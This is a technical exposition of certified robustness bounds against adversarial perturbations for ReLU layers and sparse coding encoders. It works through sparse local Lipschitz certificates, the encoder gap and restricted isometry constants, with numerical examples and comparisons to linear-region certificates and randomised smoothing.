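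The full definition also has a sparsity level for the input, which limits the definition to perturbed inputs that keep a chosen set of zero coordinates at zero. The certificate sets this level to zero because an attacker can change any pixel. The input level becomes useful when layers are stacked, because the input to a later layer is a vector with many zeros.

With $s=0$, no features have to stay at zero, and the definition reduces to the ordinary local Lipschitz condition. If the local radius is also infinite at every $x$, the map is globally Lipschitz, and its constant is the largest value of $l(x,0)$. A larger $s$ requires more features to stay at zero, which can lower the scale because fewer features are free to change, but can also shrink the radius. The best certificate usually needs a compromise between a small scale and a large radius.

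The definition allows a local radius of zero, but then it requires almost nothing. The ball contains only $x$, the inequality becomes $0\le 0$, and the only remaining condition is that the features in $I$ are zero at $x$. Every map satisfies this, even one that jumps from 0 to 1 immediately to the right of $x$. Showing that a map is sparse local Lipschitz is therefore useful only if one can also compute a positive radius and a reasonably small scale. Both have simple formulas for a ReLU layer. For sparse coding, the radius comes from a quantity called the encoder gap.

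### The certificate

Let $c$ be the predicted class and $g_j(x)$ its lead over class $j$, as before. Muthukumar and Sulam prove that if all the leads are positive, no perturbation with norm at most

$$r(x,s) = \min\left\{\rho(x,s),\ \frac{\min_{j\ne c} g_j(x)}{2\,\|A\|_2\; l(x,s)}\right\}$$

changes the label.

This is the local certificate from the previous section, except that the radius and scale now depend on $s$. The proof is nearly the same. Within the local radius, the score vector moves by at most $\|A\|_2\,l(x,s)\,\|\delta\|_2$, and a lead can shrink by at most twice that amount. The factor of 2 could allow a tie at $\|\delta\|_2=r(x,s)$, but it can be replaced by $\sqrt2$, which rules out a tie.

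The proof never uses the stable inactive set. The set matters because it gives a way to compute a small scale.

It can also improve the constant for the head. Let $J$ contain the features outside $I$. Features in $I$ are zero both before and after the perturbation, so the columns of $A$ that multiply them have no effect on the scores. The change in a lead is therefore

$$g_j(x+\delta)-g_j(x) = (a_c-a_j)_J\cdot\big(\Phi(x+\delta)-\Phi(x)\big)_J ,$$

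where the subscript keeps only the entries in $J$. Cauchy–Schwarz then certifies every perturbation smaller than

$$r_J(x,s)=\min\left\{\rho(x,s),\ \min_{j\ne c}\frac{g_j(x)}{l(x,s)\,\|(a_c-a_j)_J\|_2}\right\}.$$

This radius is never smaller than $r(x,s)$. Other certificates already use its two refinements. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, delete the columns for inactive neurons from the last weight matrix. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) uses the norm of the difference between two rows of that matrix.

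### The radius and scale of one ReLU layer

Let $\Phi(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx+b)$, and let $w_i$ be row $i$ of $W$. Neuron $i$ is inactive at $x$ when $w_i\cdot x+b_i\le 0$. A perturbation can raise this number by at most $\|w_i\|_2\|\delta\|_2$, so the neuron stays off as long as $\|\delta\|_2$ is at most the distance to its kink,

$$q_i(x)=\frac{|w_i\cdot x+b_i|}{\|w_i\|_2}.$$

No larger value would be valid, because any longer step in the direction of $w_i$ switches the neuron on.

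A set of inactive neurons stays off until the perturbation exceeds the smallest distance $q_i$ in the set. For a given $s$, the radius is largest when the set contains the $s$ inactive neurons with the largest $q_i$, so the local radius is the $s$-th largest of these distances.

For the scale, compare the features at $x$ and at a point $\tilde x$ within the local radius. The features in $I$ are zero at both points and contribute nothing to the difference. For every other neuron, ReLU does not increase the difference between the two values it receives. Hence

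$$\|\Phi(\tilde x)-\Phi(x)\|_2 \;\le\; \|W_J(\tilde x-x)\|_2 \;\le\; \|W_J\|_2\,\|\tilde x-x\|_2 ,$$

where $W_J$ is the weight matrix without the rows in $I$. The local scale is $l(x,s)=\|W_J\|_2$. The neurons in $J$ are free to switch on or off inside the ball.

Deleting rows cannot raise the operator norm, since $\|W_Jv\|_2^2$ is a sum of some of the squares that make up $\|Wv\|_2^2$. Huang and colleagues prove this for columns as well, and conclude that a bound based on the reduced matrices is never larger than the global product bound. The two bounds can be equal, because deleting rows does not always lower the norm. For example, a matrix with rows $(3,0)$ and $(0,1)$ has norm 3 with or without its second row. The norm falls only if at least one deleted row is not orthogonal to the direction that the matrix stretches most.

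As $s$ rises, the local radius never increases and the radius allowed by the margin never decreases. The certificate is the smaller of the two, so a binary search for the point where they cross finds the best $s$. Considering only the neurons farthest from switching on does not reduce the best certificate, because any other set that stays off up to a radius $\rho$ contains only neurons with $q_i\ge\rho$, and holding all such neurons at zero deletes at least as many rows.

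A small reduction in $s$ can greatly enlarge the local radius. Suppose that all 1,000 neurons in the earlier example of evenly spread kinks are off at $x$. Requiring only the farthest 900 to stay at zero, instead of all 1,000, raises the local radius from about 0.001 to about 0.1, but the rows of the other 100 neurons then remain in $W_J$.

A program can compute the distances by dividing the numbers that the layer already produces by the row norms, which it can store in advance. The operator norm takes more work because $J$ depends on the input, so the program must compute $\|W_J\|_2$ for each input. Muthukumar and Sulam also give a bound that depends only on how many rows remain. A program can compute this bound once for all inputs, but the bound has to allow for the worst choice of rows. If the attacker's perturbation is limited in $\ell_p$ norm, the denominator of $q_i$ becomes the dual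 norm of $w_i$, and the scale becomes the operator norm of $W_J$ for $\ell_p$.

Huang and colleagues obtain nearly the same reduction by fixing the size of the neighbourhood first. They compute an upper bound on each neuron's pre-activation over that neighbourhood and delete the neurons whose bound is not positive. For a single layer and a Euclidean ball, the exact upper bound is $w_i\cdot x+b_i+\|w_i\|_2\rho$, so the deleted neurons are those with $q_i\ge\rho$. Muthukumar and Sulam instead derive the neighbourhood from the number of deleted neurons, which suits a search for the largest certificate.

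### The three-neuron network again

At $x=(0.8,0.6)$, the third neuron receives $-2.4$ and its weight vector has norm 3, so it stays off up to a distance of 0.8. Removing its row from $W$ leaves the identity matrix. With $s=1$, the local radius is therefore 0.8 and the local scale is 1, compared with $\sqrt{10}\approx3.16$ for the full matrix. The margin is still 0.2, and all of the certificates below are far smaller than the local radius:

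| Weights used in the certificate | Calculation | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| all of $W$ and $2\lVert A\rVert_2$ | $0.2/(2\sqrt3\,\sqrt{10})$ | 0.018 |
| $W$ without row 3, and $2\lVert A\rVert_2$ | $0.2/(2\sqrt3)$ | 0.058 |
| $W$ without row 3, $A$ without column 3, and $2\lVert A_J\rVert_2$ | $0.2/2$ | 0.100 |
| the same reduced matrices and the pairwise norm | $0.2/\sqrt2$ | 0.141 |

The second row is the certificate of Muthukumar and Sulam. It is about three times as large as the global one, but the true distance is still 2.4 times larger, because the norm of the head includes the weights from the third neuron to the two scores. These weights are $-1$ and $1$, and they have no effect while the neuron is off. Deleting them and using the pairwise norm raises the certificate to the true distance. The new certificate is exact in this case because the reduced layer is the identity,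 which stretches every direction equally.

Parseval networks are trained to keep the operator norm of every weight matrix close to 1, which has been found to improve robustness. Muthukumar and Sulam point out that, for the certificate, it is enough for the reduced matrices to have norms close to 1. In the example, the full matrix has norm 3.16, but the reduced matrix near this input leaves out the third neuron's large weights.

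### A neuron that is almost on

Now take the three-neuron network and add a new fourth neuron with weights $(-0.06,\ 0.08)$ and bias $-0.001$. Its head weights are zero, so it affects neither score and the true distance remains 0.141. At $x$ it receives

$$-0.06\cdot0.8+0.08\cdot0.6-0.001=-0.001 ,$$

and its weight vector has norm 0.1. It is off, but a perturbation of size 0.01 is enough to bring it to its kink. There are now three possible sparsity levels:

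| $s$ | Neurons held at zero | Local radius | Local scale | Radius allowed by the margin | Certificate $r(x,s)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | unlimited | 3.163 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.8 | 1.005 | 0.057 | 0.057 |
| 2 | 3 and 4 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.058 | 0.010 |

Holding both inactive neurons at zero gives the smallest scale but the worst certificate, worse even than the global one. Letting the fourth neuron switch on raises the scale by only half a percent, from 1 to $\sqrt{1.01}$, and removes the cap of 0.01. With the pairwise norm and without the third column of the head, the certificate for $s=1$ is 0.1407, just below the true distance of 0.1414.

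The result holds even if the head weights aren't exactly zero. If the fourth neuron adds to the score of class 2 with weight 0.1, the true distance falls to 0.1405 and the sharper certificate for $s=1$ is 0.1404. With $s=2$, the certificate is still 0.01.

### The difference from linear regions

Several certificates rely on the fact that a ReLU network is piecewise linear. Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, define the activation pattern of an input as the signs of all the neurons' pre-activations. Inputs with the same pattern form a region on which the network is a single affine function. Balestriero, Cosentino and colleagues (2019), in *The Geometry of Deep Networks*, show that the regions of a layer are convex polytopes whose number grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

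Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, build a certificate from the distance $d_B$ from $x$ to the edge of its linear region and the distance $d_D$ from $x$ to the decision boundary of the affine function that applies inside that region. If $d_D\le d_B$, then $d_D$ is the exact distance to the network's decision boundary. Otherwise, the certificate guarantees only that the label is constant up to distance $d_B$. Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks*, likewise derive certificates from the polyhedron around the input on which the network is linear.

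The method is exact in the three-neuron network, where $d_B=0.6$, but adding the fourth neuron reduces $d_B$ to 0.01 and so shrinks the certificate. Croce and colleagues can improve such a bound by also checking neighbouring regions, but there may be many to check. They also report that the regions of normally trained networks are too small for meaningful guarantees.

Within the local radius, the feature map agrees with a reduced network, the one left after deleting the stable inactive neurons. This reduced network can still have kinks, so sparse local Lipschitzness doesn't require the network to be linear near $x$. With $s=1$, the reduced network in the example contains neurons 1, 2 and 4. Inside the ball of radius 0.8, neuron 4 can switch on and neuron 2 can switch off, and the bound of 1.005 on the scale covers all of these cases. Muthukumar and Sulam compare the reduction to pruning the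 network separately for each input.

They describe the distance to the edge of the region as their local radius with $s$ set to the total number of inactive neurons. The two are close but not always equal, because the edge of a region also depends on active neurons, whereas the local radius depends only on the inactive neurons in $I$. In the three-neuron network, the only inactive neuron stays off up to a distance of 0.8, but the region ends at 0.6, where the second neuron switches off.

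The sparse certificate can be smaller than the linear-region certificate. Suppose the three-neuron network has an extra active neuron with weights $(5,0)$ that adds equally to both scores. Its contribution cancels in the lead of class 1, so the true distance is still 0.141, and the linear-region certificate equals it. But the norm of the reduced weight matrix rises to $\sqrt{26}\approx5.1$, and the sparse certificate with the pairwise norm falls to 0.028. The certificates differ because the linear-region certificate uses the exact gradient of the lead within the region, while the sparse certificate multiplies two norms. Since both radii are valid, a program can compute both and keep the larger.

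An input near a region edge is therefore not necessarily fragile, although nearby edges and fragility may go together in trained networks. Patel and Montúfar repeated experiments by other researchers in which the number of regions near the training data fell late in training while robustness to attacks improved. They also prove that the density of region edges bounds how much the network's output varies over the data. That bound is on an average over inputs, so it does not certify any particular input.

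### Training networks to have stable neurons

Training affects how much a certificate gains from stable neurons. Croce and colleagues add a penalty for training inputs that lie close to the edge of their region or to the decision boundary. This pushes the points where neurons switch between active and inactive away from the data. On some data sets, they could then compute the exact distance to the decision boundary for up to 99% of test inputs.

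Huang and colleagues add a learned upper limit to each ReLU. A neuron that stays at its limit throughout the neighbourhood is constant, so it contributes nothing to the change in the features, and its row can also be removed. Muthukumar and Sulam's definition counts only features that stay at zero, but the argument for the scale applies to any constant feature. Huang and colleagues could remove more than 45% of the rows and columns when they added a loss that rewards constant neurons.

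*Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) instead takes neurons that may switch on or off within the neighbourhood and replaces some of their ReLUs with linear functions. It chooses which to replace using a score that multiplies the range of values a neuron can receive by the size of its outgoing weights. The fourth neuron in the example with zero head weights would score zero, yet it alone reduces the local radius from 0.8 to 0.01 when $s=2$.

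## Certificates for sparse coding encoders

A ReLU layer computes each feature separately, so the distance at which a neuron switches on has a simple formula. A sparse coding encoder instead solves one optimisation problem for all its features, so each feature depends on the others. Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020) derived a local radius and a local scale for this encoder in *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*. Their certificate is a special case of the general theorem that Muthukumar and Sulam proved two years later.

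### The Lasso encoder

Sparse coding approximates an input by a weighted sum of a few patterns. For handwritten digits, the patterns might look like pen strokes. They are the columns $D_1,\dots,D_p$ of a matrix $D$, the dictionary. Each column is called an atom and has length 1. The features are the weights that minimise

$$\Phi(x)=\arg\min_{z}\ \tfrac12\|x-Dz\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_1 .$$

The first term is half the squared error of the reconstruction $Dz$. The second is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, multiplied by a positive number $\lambda$. Statisticians call this problem the Lasso. The vector of weights, or code, usually contains many exact zeros, and a larger $\lambda$ tends to produce more of them. In supervised sparse coding, training adjusts $D$ and the linear head together, so that the features help predict the label as well as reconstruct the input.

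If the dictionary has more atoms than the input has dimensions, several codes can reach the same minimum. Sulam and colleagues assume that the solution is unique, or that a deterministic solver always returns the same one. In either case the reconstruction $D\Phi(x)$ is unique, because the squared error is strictly convex in $Dz$.

### Why most atoms stay out of the code

Let $e=x-D\Phi(x)$ be the residual, the part of the input that the code leaves unexplained. The inner product $D_i\cdot e$ is the correlation of atom $i$ with the residual. If we change feature $i$ from $z_i$ to $z_i+h$ and keep the others fixed, the cost changes by

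$$-h\,(D_i\cdot e)+\tfrac12h^2+\lambda\big(|z_i+h|-|z_i|\big).$$

If $z_i=0$, the last term is $\lambda|h|$. For a small $h$ with the same sign as $D_i\cdot e$, the error falls at the rate $|D_i\cdot e|$ and the penalty rises at the rate $\lambda$, so the code can be optimal only if $|D_i\cdot e|\le\lambda$. If $z_i\neq0$, the two rates must cancel, so $D_i\cdot e=\lambda$ when $z_i>0$ and $D_i\cdot e=-\lambda$ when $z_i<0$.

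Every atom in the code therefore has an absolute correlation of exactly $\lambda$. An atom with a smaller absolute correlation must have a feature of zero, because using it would reduce the error by less than it adds to the penalty. The gap $\lambda-|D_i\cdot e|$ measures how far atom $i$ is from entering the code.

### The encoder gap

For sparse coding, the encoder gap replaces the distances to the kinks of a ReLU layer. Sulam and colleagues take this gap from *Sparsity-Based Generalization Bounds for Predictive Sparse Coding* (Mehta and Gray, 2013), which studied generalisation without an attacker.

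Let $t$ be the active budget, the number of features allowed to be non-zero. The other $p-t$ atoms must stay out of the code. The gap is

$$\tau_t(x)=\max_{|I|=p-t}\ \min_{i\in I}\ \big(\lambda-|D_i\cdot e|\big).$$

The maximum selects the $p-t$ atoms farthest from entering the code, and the minimum gives the distance of the nearest one among them. A program can compute the gap by sorting the $p$ values $\lambda-|D_i\cdot e|$ in increasing order and taking entry $t+1$.

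Suppose that $\lambda=0.2$ and that five atoms have correlations 0.2, 0.2, 0.199, 0.12 and 0.05, with only the first two in the code. Their distances from entering are 0, 0, 0.001, 0.08 and 0.15. With a budget of $t=2$, the gap is only 0.001 because of the third atom. With $t=3$, the third atom is allowed to enter, so the gap rises to 0.08. *On the Sample Complexity of Predictive Sparse Coding* (Mehta and Gray, 2012), which still calls the gap the $s$-margin, recommends a budget slightly larger than the number of non-zero features for this reason. Mehta and Gray report that a few spare places were enough to avoid very small gaps in their experiments.

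This matches the treatment of a ReLU neuron that is almost on. The gap never falls as $t$ grows, but a larger budget allows more atoms to be active together, and correlations between those atoms can make the code less stable.

### Correlated atoms and the restricted isometry constant

When two atoms are nearly parallel, a tiny change in the input can shift a lot of weight from one to the other. Suppose two atoms in the plane have inner product 0.98, and both features are positive for some input. The difference $D_2-D_1$ has length $\sqrt{2-1.96}=0.2$. Adding $0.05\,(D_2-D_1)$ to the input, a perturbation of size 0.01, lowers the first feature by 0.05 and raises the second by 0.05, if both stay positive. The residual does not change, so the new code still satisfies the optimality conditions. The features move by $0.05\sqrt2\approx0.071$, about seven times as far as the input.

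The restricted isometry constant $\eta_t$ limits this effect. It is the smallest number such that

$$(1-\eta_t)\|z\|_2^2\ \le\ \|Dz\|_2^2\ \le\ (1+\eta_t)\|z\|_2^2$$

for every vector $z$ with at most $t$ non-zero entries. If $\eta_t=0$, any $t$ atoms are orthogonal to each other and $D$ preserves the length of every such $z$. In the two-atom example $\eta_2=0.98$, and $1/\sqrt{1-0.98}\approx7.07$ is exactly the factor by which the code moved. The certificate uses only the lower inequality and needs $\eta_t<1$.

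Computing $\eta_t$ for a given dictionary is generally intractable. Checking every set of 15 atoms from a dictionary of 256 would mean checking more than $10^{23}$ sets. There are two upper bounds that a program can compute from the inner products between atoms. The mutual coherence is the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms:

$$\mu=\max_{i\ne j}|D_i\cdot D_j| .$$

The Babel function adds up the correlations between one atom and $k$ others, and takes the worst case:

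$$\mu_{(k)}=\max_{|\Lambda|=k}\ \max_{j\notin\Lambda}\ \sum_{i\in\Lambda}|D_i\cdot D_j| .$$

For each atom, one adds its $k$ largest absolute inner products with the other atoms. The largest of these sums is $\mu_{(k)}$.

These quantities satisfy $\eta_t\le\mu_{(t-1)}\le(t-1)\mu$. For the first inequality, the inner products of any $t$ atoms form a $t\times t$ matrix with ones on its diagonal. By Gershgorin's theorem, each eigenvalue of this matrix differs from 1 by at most the sum of the absolute off-diagonal entries in some row, and that sum is at most $\mu_{(t-1)}$. The second inequality holds because $\mu_{(t-1)}$ is a sum of $t-1$ terms, each at most $\mu$.

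The Babel function can give a much tighter bound than coherence. If every atom has inner product 0.5 with one other atom and 0.01 with all the rest, the coherence bound on $\eta_{10}$ is $9\times0.5=4.5$, which is useless, while the Babel function gives $0.5+8\times0.01=0.58$. Both bounds are poor for convolutional dictionaries, which contain shifted copies of the same pattern, because neighbouring copies are often strongly correlated. Sulam and colleagues warn that the coherence conditions may become prohibitive for these dictionaries.

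### How far a perturbation can move the code

The stability lemma combines the two quantities. If $\tau_t(x)>2\nu$ and $\eta_t<1$, then every perturbation $\delta$ of norm at most $\nu$ satisfies

$$\|\Phi(x+\delta)-\Phi(x)\|_2\le\frac{\nu}{\sqrt{1-\eta_t}} .$$

The proof first shows that the reconstruction moves no farther than the input. Sulam and colleagues do this by rewriting the Lasso as a quadratic program, but the optimality conditions also give a short argument. Let $e'$ be the residual at $x+\delta$, and let $u=D\Phi(x+\delta)-D\Phi(x)$ be the change in the reconstruction. Since no atom's correlation with $e$ exceeds $\lambda$ in absolute value, $e\cdot Dz\le\lambda\|z\|_1$ for every $z$. For $z=\Phi(x)$ the two sides are equal. Subtracting gives

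$$e\cdot u\ \le\ \lambda\big(\|\Phi(x+\delta)\|_1-\|\Phi(x)\|_1\big)\ \le\ e'\cdot u ,$$

where the second inequality follows from the same argument at $x+\delta$. Hence $(e'-e)\cdot u\ge0$. The residual changes by $e'-e=\delta-u$, so

$$\|\delta\|_2^2=\|u\|_2^2+\|\delta-u\|_2^2+2\,u\cdot(\delta-u)\ \ge\ \|u\|_2^2+\|\delta-u\|_2^2 .$$

Neither the reconstruction nor the residual can therefore move by more than $\|\delta\|_2$. This holds for every dictionary and requires no encoder gap.

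The next step uses the gap to show that the inactive atoms stay inactive. Let $I$ be the set of $p-t$ atoms that defines the gap. At $x$, their correlations are at most $\lambda-\tau_t(x)$ in absolute value. Sulam and colleagues show that the perturbation changes each of these correlations by at most $2\nu$, with $\nu$ from the change in the input and $\nu$ from the change in the reconstruction. If the gap exceeds $2\nu$, the correlations stay below $\lambda$ in absolute value, and every atom in $I$ stays out of the code.

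Both codes now use only the $t$ atoms outside $I$, so their difference has at most $t$ non-zero entries. The restricted isometry inequality then gives

$$(1-\eta_t)\,\|\Phi(x+\delta)-\Phi(x)\|_2^2\ \le\ \|u\|_2^2\ \le\ \nu^2 ,$$

which is the lemma. The $t$ atoms may enter or leave the code under the perturbation, and their features may change sign. This also shows that the code is unique when the gap is positive and $\eta_t<1$. All optimal codes have the same reconstruction and use the same $t$ linearly independent atoms, so their weights must be equal.

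The factor of 2 in the condition on the gap is unnecessary. The changes in the input and the reconstruction partly cancel in the residual, which changes by at most $\nu$. Since atoms have length 1, their correlations with the residual also change by at most $\nu$, so a gap larger than $\nu$ is enough to keep the atoms in $I$ inactive.

### The certificate

Let $\kappa=\max_{i\ne j}\|a_i-a_j\|_2$ be the largest distance between two rows of the head. While the lemma applies, no lead can shrink by more than $\kappa\nu/\sqrt{1-\eta_t}$. Sulam and colleagues conclude that the label stays the same for every perturbation of norm at most

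$$r(x,t)=\min\left\{\frac{\tau_t(x)}2,\ \frac{\min_{j\ne c}g_j(x)\,\sqrt{1-\eta_t}}{\kappa}\right\},$$

provided that the margin is positive. In the terms of the previous section, the local radius is $\tau_t/2$, the local scale is $1/\sqrt{1-\eta_t}$ and the sparsity level is $s=p-t$. The notation differs between the two papers. In the 2020 paper, $s$ stands for the budget that $t$ denotes here, so a larger $s$ there means fewer features held at zero.

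To compute the radius, Sulam and colleagues replace $\eta_t$ with $\mu_{(t-1)}$, which can only make the radius smaller, and choose the $t$ that gives the largest radius. Sorting the correlations once gives $\tau_t$ for every budget, and the Babel function needs computing only once per dictionary. Solving the Lasso accurately takes the most computation.

The certificate can be improved without new assumptions. First, $\tau_t$ can replace $\tau_t/2$, as the bound on the residual shows. Second, $\eta_t$ allows for the worst set of $t$ atoms in the dictionary, while the proof uses only the set $J$ of atoms outside $I$, which is known for each input. The smallest singular value of the submatrix $D_J$, written $\sigma_{\min}(D_J)$, can therefore replace $\sqrt{1-\eta_t}$. It is never smaller, and a standard singular value decomposition computes it. The pairwise norms restricted to $J$ can also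 replace $\kappa$, as for ReLU layers. The label is then constant for every perturbation smaller than

$$r_J(x,t)=\min\left\{\tau_t(x),\ \min_{j\ne c}\frac{g_j(x)\,\sigma_{\min}(D_J)}{\|(a_c-a_j)_J\|_2}\right\}.$$

The price is one decomposition for each input and each budget that the program tries.

### An example with three features

When $D$ is the identity matrix, the encoder applies soft thresholding to each coordinate separately. It moves the coordinate towards zero by $\lambda$, or sets it to zero if it would cross zero. For $\lambda=0.2$ and $x=(0.9,\,0.3,\,0.05)$, the code is $(0.7,\,0.1,\,0)$ and the residual is $(0.2,\,0.2,\,0.05)$.

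Let the score of class 1 be the first feature and the score of class 2 the second. The classifier predicts class 1 with a margin of 0.6. The rows of the head are $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$, so $\kappa=\sqrt2$, and since the atoms are orthogonal, $\eta_2=0$. The three atoms are 0, 0 and 0.15 away from entering the code, which gives $\tau_2=0.15$. The certificate is

$$\min\{0.15/2,\ 0.6/\sqrt2\}=\min\{0.075,\ 0.424\}=0.075 .$$

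The nearest point with equal scores is $(0.6,\,0.6,\,0.05)$, where both features are 0.4. It is $0.3\sqrt2\approx0.424$ from $x$, more than five times the certificate.

The loss comes entirely from the third atom. The certificate is only 0.075 because it requires this atom to stay out of the code, although neither class uses its feature. Half of the lost radius isn't needed to keep the atom out, because the third feature becomes non-zero only when $x_3$ exceeds 0.2, at a distance of 0.15, which is the full gap. The improved certificate with $t=2$ is therefore 0.15.

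To certify the true distance, we have to let the third feature become nonzero. Soft thresholding never increases the distance between two numbers, since its slope is either 0 or 1. The whole encoder therefore has global Lipschitz constant 1, and the margin-over-Lipschitz theorem certifies $0.6/\sqrt2\approx0.424$ without requiring a gap. In the sparse certificate, this corresponds to a budget of $t=3$, which leaves no atom to hold at zero and removes the first term of the minimum. The published definition of the gap does not cover this case because it needs a fourth number, and there are only three.

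The same shortcut works whenever the atoms are linearly independent. The reconstruction moves by at most $\|\delta\|_2$, so the code moves by at most $\|\delta\|_2/\sigma_{\min}(D)$. With more atoms than dimensions, the atoms are linearly dependent and $\eta_p\ge1$, so this argument fails for the full dictionary. The gap then helps by restricting the change in the code to $t$ atoms, which can still be linearly independent.

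### Earlier results for sparsely generated data

Before 2020, robustness guarantees for sparse coding depended on assumptions about how the data was generated. *Adversarial Noise Attacks of Deep Learning Architectures* (Romano, Aberdam and colleagues, 2018) assumes that each clean input is exactly $D\Gamma$ for a known dictionary $D$ and a sparse vector $\Gamma$, and that a known linear rule applied to $\Gamma$ determines the label. Under these assumptions, the paper bounds the noise that a classifier can tolerate in terms of the number of non-zeros in $\Gamma$, the correlations between atoms and the smallest margin in the data.

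Romano and colleagues also analyze several layers of sparse coding and compare two ways to estimate the codes. Layered thresholding multiplies by the transposed dictionary and applies a non-negative soft threshold, which is the same computation as a ReLU layer with a negative bias. Layered basis pursuit solves a Lasso at each layer. They find layered basis pursuit more stable, both in theory and in tests with a one-step gradient attack on three image data sets. They acknowledge that their assumptions do not hold in the tests on real images, because the true dictionary is unknown. The theorems therefore cannot certify a particular photograph.

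Sulam and his colleagues replaced the assumption about where the data came from with the encoder gap. The gap depends only on the input and the trained dictionary, so anyone with the model can compute it. The theorem still holds for an input with a small gap, but the certificate is small.

They also argue that sparsely generated data have a positive gap. Let $x=Dz+v$, where $z$ has at most $k$ non-zero entries, the noise $v$ has norm at most $\epsilon$, and $k<\frac13(1+1/\mu)$. They use a known result that, for $\lambda=4\epsilon$, each feature is within $7.5\epsilon$ of the corresponding entry of $z$ and the code uses no atom outside the support of $z$. They then derive a gap of at least $\epsilon(4-7.5\mu)$.

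That derivation seems to leave out two terms. The noise can correlate with each atom by up to $\epsilon$, and the errors in all $k$ features add up, so $7.5\mu$ should be $7.5k\mu$. With both corrections the bound is $\epsilon(3-7.5k\mu)$. The condition on $k$ keeps this above $\epsilon(0.5-2.5\mu)$, so the gap is positive when the coherence is below 0.2. This guarantee is much weaker than the published one.

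Measured gaps can be positive even where this argument does not apply. Sulam and colleagues generated noisy signals with $k=15$ from 120 atoms in 100 dimensions. The Welch bound, a standard lower bound on coherence, implies that $\mu$ is at least 0.041 for any such dictionary, so the condition can hold only if $k$ is at most 8. They still report positive gaps for suitable budgets, and also for images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). In all three cases, the gap grew with $\lambda$ and with the budget. They have no theory of why training produces dictionaries with useful gaps.

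### The 2020 experiments

Sulam and colleagues first tested the certificate on synthetic data with two classes. They generated inputs from sparse codes, using a dictionary of 120 atoms in 100 dimensions with coherence 0.054, and scaled the inputs to length 1. They labeled the inputs with a random linear rule on the encoder's features and discarded those with a margin below 0.05. The classifier therefore had perfect accuracy before any attack.

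Sulam and colleagues then attacked the classifier with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the input to raise the loss while keeping the perturbation within a budget. Accuracy under attack was still perfect at the smallest certified radius over all the inputs, as the theorem requires, and began to fall only at larger budgets. They describe the bound as "somewhat loose".

Part of the looseness may come from the bound on $\eta_t$. For a budget of 15, the coherence bound is $14\times0.054=0.756$, which multiplies the margin term by $\sqrt{1-0.756}\approx0.49$. This bound alone gives no certificate for budgets above 19, even though the dictionary's coherence, 0.054, is already close to the lowest possible for its size. Using the Babel function or $\sigma_{\min}(D_J)$ instead can only tighten the bound.

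A second synthetic test used classes that no linear classifier on the features separates perfectly. Sulam and colleagues chose a margin that 75% of the validation inputs reached and computed the corresponding radius. Accuracy under attack cannot fall below 75% within that radius, and their attacks were consistent with this bound.

The MNIST experiments used dictionaries of 256 atoms with $\lambda=0.2$ and $\lambda=0.3$. The training loss included a penalty on $\|I-D^{\top}D\|_F^2$, the sum of squared entries of $I-D^{\top}D$, which pushes the atoms towards being orthogonal. The dictionary was first trained to reconstruct the images and then trained together with the head for 35 passes over the data, with $\lambda$ raised gradually to its final value.

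During training, 25 steps of an iterative algorithm approximated the code. This approximation is not accurate enough for a certificate, because the gap is defined by the optimality conditions of the exact solution. At test time, the iterative algorithm only identified the non-zero features, and their values were then computed exactly.

Sulam and colleagues computed certified accuracy on 200 test images for radii up to 0.15 and compared it with randomised smoothing at several noise levels. They plot smoothing with standard deviations up to 0.10 and describe the two methods as comparable. With 200 images, a certified accuracy of 90% has a standard error of about two percentage points, so small differences between the curves are weak evidence that either method is better.

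Each noise level gives a different smoothed classifier. In these experiments, the smoothed classifiers' certificates had a failure probability of 0.01% and required many evaluations per image. The sparse certificate is deterministic and applies to the original model, but it needs a Lasso encoder with a known dictionary, while smoothing works with any classifier.

The encoder gap may not have been necessary in the MNIST experiment. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so 256 atoms can be linearly independent, and the training penalty encourages this. If the smallest singular value of the trained dictionary was 0.8, for example, the encoder had a global Lipschitz constant of at most 1.25, and the ordinary margin-over-Lipschitz certificate would have applied without the gap limiting the certified radius. A dictionary with more atoms than pixels would have been a better test of what the gap adds.

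### The cap on the radius and its price

The gap is the amount by which a correlation falls short of $\lambda$, so it cannot exceed $\lambda$. The published certificate therefore cannot exceed $\lambda/2$, whatever the margin. This limits the certified radius to 0.10 for the first MNIST model and 0.15 for the second. If the images had norm at most 1, as the theory assumes, a radius of 0.15 is 15% of the maximum norm.

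Using the full gap raises the cap to $\lambda$. This at most doubles the best radius at a given input, and it makes no difference where the margin term is already the smaller of the two.

Raising $\lambda$ also raises the cap, but it moves the features towards zero and can reduce the margin. The three-feature example shows both effects. The table uses the published certificate with a budget of 2, which is the best budget for each of these values. The last column is the distance to the nearest point where the two scores are equal.

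| $\lambda$ | Code | Half the gap | Radius allowed by the margin | Certificate | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $(0.7,\ 0.1,\ 0)$ | 0.075 | 0.424 | 0.075 | 0.424 |
| 0.4 | $(0.5,\ 0,\ 0)$ | 0.175 | 0.354 | 0.175 | 0.424 |
| 0.6 | $(0.3,\ 0,\ 0)$ | 0.275 | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.300 |
| 0.8 | $(0.1,\ 0,\ 0)$ | 0.375 | 0.071 | 0.071 | 0.100 |

The certificate grows with $\lambda$ until the margin term becomes the smaller one, and then it shrinks. Between $\lambda=0.2$ and $\lambda=0.6$, the certificate almost triples while the true distance falls from 0.424 to 0.3. A larger certificate after retraining with a larger $\lambda$ therefore does not prove that the classifier has become more robust.

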